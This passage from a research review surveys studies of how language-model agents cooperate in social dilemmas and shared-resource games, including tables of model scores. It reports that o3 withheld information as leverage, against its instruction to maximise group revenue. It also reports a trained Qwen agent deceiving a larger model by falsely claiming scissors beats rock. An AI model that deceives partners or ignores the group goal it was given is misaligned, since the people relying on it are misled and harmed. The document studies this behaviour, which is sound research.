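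The clearer finding is that the score didn't measure cooperation as the organisers had defined it. They wanted agents that promoted everyone's welfare, but scored them on the average reward of one group. The winning agents cooperated closely with their own side, sharing out jobs in Clean Up and leaving each other's walls alone in Territory: Rooms. Unlike the independent learners of 2017, each of which sought only its own reward, these agents had been written to serve a group that didn't include the strangers.

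With that objective, though, greater ability could make an entry treat strangers worse. MeltingTeam, which trained its agents by reinforcement learning, thought the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own side and defect against everyone else. It found that agents could not easily tell from images which group a player belonged to, so it trained them simply to cooperate. Agents better at recognising their own side would have let the team carry out its original plan. These agents treated strangers well partly because they had trouble recognising them, much as the small networks in Gathering may have been peaceful because they were bad at aiming.

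## Language-model agents, and whether the game still decides

The agents in earlier experiments learned one game from scratch or followed rules that people had written for it. A language model has already learned from a huge body of text before it meets the game. Researchers usually describe the rules in a prompt, ask for a move and leave the model's weights unchanged. This affects what a comparison of abilities can show:

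- A model can usually cooperate or defect just by naming its choice. It doesn't have to learn to aim a beam or meet a partner, so the difficulty of carrying out a behaviour, which was central to the 2017 explanation, matters less.
- The agent's goal comes from the prompt, and some prompts don't give one. Two studies can use the same payoffs and ask for different things.
- Models differ in more than size, so comparing them tests capability and not capacity.
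- Many studies fill a group with copies of one model. Switching to a stronger model then changes an agent and its partners together.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) comes closer to varying size alone, by comparing models from the Qwen3 family of 2025. In a game that tests how far players reason about each other's reasoning, larger models chose more like people, with the distance from human choices falling from 0.637 for the model with 4 billion weights to 0.062 for the one with 32 billion. Cooperation did not vary consistently with size. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them, although the same laboratory released both models in 2024 and both have about 7 billion weights.

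### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents in a game that gives none of them a reason to defect. Ten agents running the same model play for 20 rounds. They hold 100 pieces of information between them, and each always has two tasks that require four particular pieces. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it completes. It can look up who holds a piece, ask for it, send copies of its own pieces and submit finished tasks. All of these actions are free and unlimited.

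Sending a piece does not change the sender's earnings, so greed and fear are both zero. The agents are instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as possible. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete about 200. A program that followed this policy completed 204. The table gives the output of eight models, all from 2025, as a percentage of that figure, first in the normal game and then with half of the exchange automated.

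| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 did much worse than the less capable o3-mini. Across the eight models, output did not correlate significantly with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers (r = 0.16, p = 0.71). But with only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected.

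The automated versions were meant to distinguish unwillingness from inability. When the system makes all the requests, low output should mean that agents are withholding information. When the system answers all the requests, low output should mean that agents are failing to ask for pieces or submit tasks. By this test, o3 was able to do the task but unwilling to share information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to share but not very good at requesting pieces and submitting tasks.

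The results for o3-mini don't fit this reading well. Automating its requests should have made the game easier, but its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent. In the normal game, its agents had answered 95 per cent of requests. Perhaps the stream of automatic requests changed how they behaved. If so, the 17 per cent figure doesn't measure their willingness to help in the normal game.

The evidence about o3 is stronger. It answered 60 per cent of requests, and 39 per cent of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. In one note, o3 called a piece "a great bargaining chip". Notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents $1,000 for each piece they sent, o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to about 100. Spelling out the best policy in the instructions raised o3's output by 83 per cent. The bonus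 may have worked partly as another instruction, since it also signals that sending is desirable, but it raised output much more than the explicit instructions did.

Model size was also a poor guide to team success in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), where helping means giving something up. Teams of OLMo3.1-32B succeeded 27 per cent of the time, while teams of Qwen3.6-27B, a model of similar size, succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Teams of Mistral NeMo 12B never succeeded, but only 7 per cent of the model's output was in a valid format, so this is weak evidence about whether it would have helped.

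### When defecting pays

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models in four dilemmas and then changed the rules to make cooperation worthwhile. The games were a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The team told the agents to maximise their own points. They used GPT-4o from May 2024 and four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last with and without step-by-step reasoning.

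In the unmodified games, the 2025 models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it defected about 80 per cent of the time. Like the small networks in Gathering, it may have seemed more cooperative partly because it was worse at pursuing its own reward. It sometimes identified one action as better but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

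An agent that defects in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is also doing what its instructions ask. To see whether the same agents would cooperate when it paid, the team added four kinds of rules:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round.
- With reputation, partners change every round, but agents can see how a new partner has behaved. In one version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners behaved.
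- With mediation, agents can let a mediator choose for them, according to a rule that everyone knows in advance.
- With contracts, agents agree on payments to each other that depend on their actions.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on them.

A contract can remove the dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma here has payoffs R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. T then falls to 1 and S rises to 2, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1 whatever the other player does.

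A mediator can have a similar effect by cooperating for both players if both use it, and defecting for a player who uses it alone. A player who delegates then can't be exploited, so the other player can't gain by refusing to delegate and defecting.

The next table shows average scores across the four games, scaled so that 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The last column shows the result when the team simulated selection by starting with equal shares of each model and repeatedly increasing the shares of those that earned more.

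| Rules | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection for individual earnings made cooperation rarer in the unmodified games and almost universal under three of the added rules. This process changed only the mix of models, and no model learned anything during it.

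This is good evidence that incentives can determine how capable agents treat each other, because the models and their selfish instructions stayed the same. Ability still mattered when the rules rewarded cooperation. With mediation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.85 and 0.87, while GPT-4o, which had cooperated most in the unmodified games, had the lowest score, 0.24.

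Incentives don't explain all the differences between the rules. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, a game lasts five rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma expect 10 points each, while one who always defects against a partner who never cooperates again after a defection expects 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of rules can support full cooperation between selfish players, given suitable conditions. Yet agents used reputations poorly, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They evidently found it harder to learn to cooperate under some rules than others, even though they only had to name a choice.

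Newer models don't always defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) scores the Nash equilibrium as 0 and the best joint outcome as 1, so two players who always defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would score 0. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in a public goods game, and in a game where players prefer different ways of coordinating. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of two-player game.

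These agents played copies of themselves, which may have helped them cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), also from August, researchers told agents how similar they were to their partner. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent.

If similarity is the chance p that both players make the same choice, the expected payoff in the CoopEval version of the game is 2p for cooperating and p + 3(1 − p) for defecting. Cooperating is better when p exceeds 75 per cent. It is debatable whether an agent should reason this way, because its choice doesn't cause its partner's. Three models also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, so a hint in the prompt can affect their choices as well as the payoffs can. Similarity was much less effective with more than two players.

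### Reasoning models in a public goods game

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Seven copies of a model play a 15-round game. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common pool, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally.

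If all seven agents share a pool, an agent gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes. But if everyone contributes everything, each agent receives 32 tokens instead of keeping 20. Agents can also choose whether to join a group whose members can spend tokens to reward or punish each other.

Free-riding here means contributing five tokens or fewer:

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free-riding |
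|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

The models date from 2024, except o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025. Every ordinary model contributed more on average than any reasoning model. When o1-mini's agents explained their choices, they sometimes gave the standard argument for free-riding, that contributing nothing maximises one's own payoff when nobody can impose sanctions.

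It is less clear that reasoning itself caused the difference. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else in the company's training could have played a part. And o3-mini contributed more, not less, when set to a higher reasoning effort. That comparison is weak too, because the team could afford only one run at high effort. It could also afford only one run of o1-preview, while the other models had five each.

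In CoopEval, models defected in the unmodified games whether or not they used reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that even non-reasoning models now learn from text that reasoning models have produced. The instructions may also explain part of the difference. CoopEval's agents were trying to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no goal.

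### More history and more training

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the problems of comparing unrelated models by keeping each model the same and changing how many past rounds it could see. The study tested seven models released by 2025 in four repeated dilemmas of up to 500 rounds. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it could see two rounds and 21 per cent when it could see 80.

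Agents often did worse with no history than with a little, since without any they could not respond to each other's behaviour. With a long history, agents can still see an old defection and may retaliate many rounds later. When the team replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, cooperation largely recovered, so prompt length alone did not explain the decline. Asking agents to choose without writing out their reasoning also often reduced the decline.

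In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven open models at three stages of training. The first is a base model, which has learned to predict text. Developers then train it on example answers, and later on people's preferences or other rewards. The number of weights stays the same within each series, so size doesn't explain the differences between stages.

Copies of each model played for 200 rounds, and the prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one. In the public goods game, the team varied how much of each contributed unit returned to its contributor. These are the average cooperation rates when agents could see 40 rounds:

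| Return to the contributor | Base model | After training on examples | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 43% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 59% | 39% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 35% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 34% | 31% |

Trained models cooperated less than base models at every return and responded more strongly when cooperation required a greater sacrifice. Base models' steadier cooperation may reflect insensitivity to the payoffs rather than goodwill. Training also made models more sensitive to history. Extending the history from two rounds to 40 reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 after training on examples and 11 after the final stage of training.

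The trained models were instructed to maximise long-run payoffs, but they earned less on average because they contributed less. They responded more to the immediate loss from cooperating without making better use of the repeated game, so their lower contributions do not show that they had become better at pursuing their own interests.

### Whether only large models can preserve a shared resource

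In the harvesting games of 2017 and 2018, agents had to learn both how to preserve apples and whether preserving them was worthwhile. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave language models a similar problem called GovSim. Five agents share a lake containing up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons remain, the stock collapses. Two other versions, about grazing and pollution, use the same mathematics.

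With a full lake, each agent can safely take 10 tons a month. If all five take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty. Taking 10 tons a month for 12 months would give each agent 120 tons.

Even a selfish agent can lose by overfishing early. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each. The remaining 40 tons double to 80, so the sustainable catch falls to 8 tons each. If everyone then keeps to that limit, the greedy agent has gained 10 tons but loses 2 in every later month, so its gain is gone after five months. In the final month, though, a selfish agent has no reason to leave any fish.

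Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models available in 2024, running each 15 times across the three versions. GPT-4o kept the resource going for 12 months in 8 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. They concluded that only the largest and most powerful models could succeed, and attributed most failures to an inability to work out the long-term effects of overuse.

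The evidence that capability matters was always stronger than the evidence that size does. Llama-3-70B exhausted the resource in the first month of every run, as did the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, then found that some newer small models could succeed, notably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-weight model from 2025 trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. Better training had apparently made up for much of the difference in size.

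Silverio and colleagues also re-examined a prompt that had improved results in the original study. It asks agents to imagine what would happen if everyone acted as they did, a moral test known as universalization. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) shows that the prompt also gives the sustainable limit and warns that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more. Silverio and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from giving agents this limit rather than the moral principle. Many agents had evidently failed because they couldn't calculate a safe catch, though knowing the limit doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect it.

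A model that can calculate the consequences of its choices therefore has good reason to save fish in GovSim and to keep its tokens in a single round of the public goods game. This may help explain why a reasoning-trained model did well in GovSim while others free-rode in the public goods game. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and prompts differed and only the GovSim agents could talk to each other.

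Gallego's work on Clean Up shows how better information can help when agents already share an objective. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026, each wrote a program for ten agents to run and revised it three times. When the models saw only the average reward between revisions, the group finally earned 1.14 per step with Claude's program and 1.79 with Gemini's. When the models also saw measures such as equality and sustainability, the group earned 1.37 and 2.75. Average reward can be low because too few agents clean or because too many do, and the extra measures helped the models distinguish between these problems.

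### A contest in which everyone used the same model

The successor to the 2023 Melting Pot contest took place in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, from December 2025, describes the contest, which had 197 participants and agents from 25 teams. All the agents used Gemma 2, a 2024 model with 9 billion weights. Teams could change only the code around the model, for example by adding a memory, doing calculations or reorganising the information the model received. Differences between entries therefore came from their design.

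The agents played in five kinds of text-based world:

- friends choosing which pub to visit;
- merchants haggling over prices;
- workers deciding whether to strike;
- villages negotiating an alliance against raiders;
- contestants on a reality show playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt.

As in Melting Pot, an agent could be in the majority or the minority among unfamiliar players. The organisers tried to avoid the 2023 contest's scoring problem by choosing situations where an agent would do well only by finding gains that others could share. They also included some uncooperative partners to test whether agents could avoid being exploited.

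The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required them. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

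Some agents made selfish choices, but others lost track of their goals or produced irrelevant text, often because of the model's limitations, so the low scores don't show that the agents were unwilling to cooperate. Participants also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the 14 hidden ones, so some teams may have tuned their agents too closely to the situations they knew. Every team used the same small model, so the contest didn't test whether a stronger one would have cooperated more.

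### Training language models on their own rewards

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) ran the closest parallel to the 2017 experiments in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning instead of only prompting them to play. The models learned independently, like the agents in Gathering and Wolfpack, but started with what they had already learned from text.

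The training algorithm plays several games from the same random starting conditions and compares each game's reward with the average of the others. It then makes the moves from the better games more likely. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained this way in three two-player dilemmas all ended up playing greedily.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every model started out earning more than greedy play would, then gradually fell to the greedy level. In the two more complicated games, Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy play before their rewards fell again. This resembles the 2017 harvesting game, where agents did worse as a group after they got better at pursuing individual reward.

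One of these games, Trust-and-Split, shows what the agents learned. Two players divide ten coins in each round. Each has a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then claim coins. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

The players do best if they report their hands honestly and give all the coins to whoever values them more. Together they then earn 100 per round, or an average of 50 each if they win equally often. If both always claim all the coins, they get five each and average only 27.5. Agents trained on their own rewards learned to report their hands honestly but still claim all the coins.

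The team also trained reward-sharing agents, and agents that used advantage alignment, the method of conditional helping that Duque and colleagues had tested in Commons Harvest. The table shows average rewards per round for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward-sharing | Reward-sharing | 49.9 | 49.9 |
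| Reward-sharing | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment | Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage alignment | Reward-sharing | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The first three rows form an empirical payoff matrix like those of 2017, with reward-sharing agents as cooperators and own-reward agents as defectors. R is 49.9, S is 17.5, T is 50.6 and P is 27.5, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed is only 0.7 while fear is 10, so an agent gains almost nothing by exploiting a reliable cooperator but loses a lot by cooperating with a defector. Independent learners still reached the worst joint outcome in the table, even though the same model could learn the skills needed for the best one.

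Advantage alignment did better, but not reliably. Two of its eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and its agents exploited unconditional cooperators to some extent. When the team tried the method on Olmo3 7B with the same settings, all three runs broke down.

Piche and colleagues compared model families rather than network sizes, so their study doesn't repeat the 2017 test. But one of their experiments shows that a smaller model can learn to exploit a larger one. They trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a 2025 model about 17 times its size, running with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to exploit the larger model. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and asked for more coins, and the larger model accepted this.

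When the team instead trained an agent against a fixed partner that used advantage alignment, exploitation didn't benefit the agent, because the partner responded to greedy claims with greedy claims of its own. The agent still learned only from its own reward, but this time it learned to cooperate.
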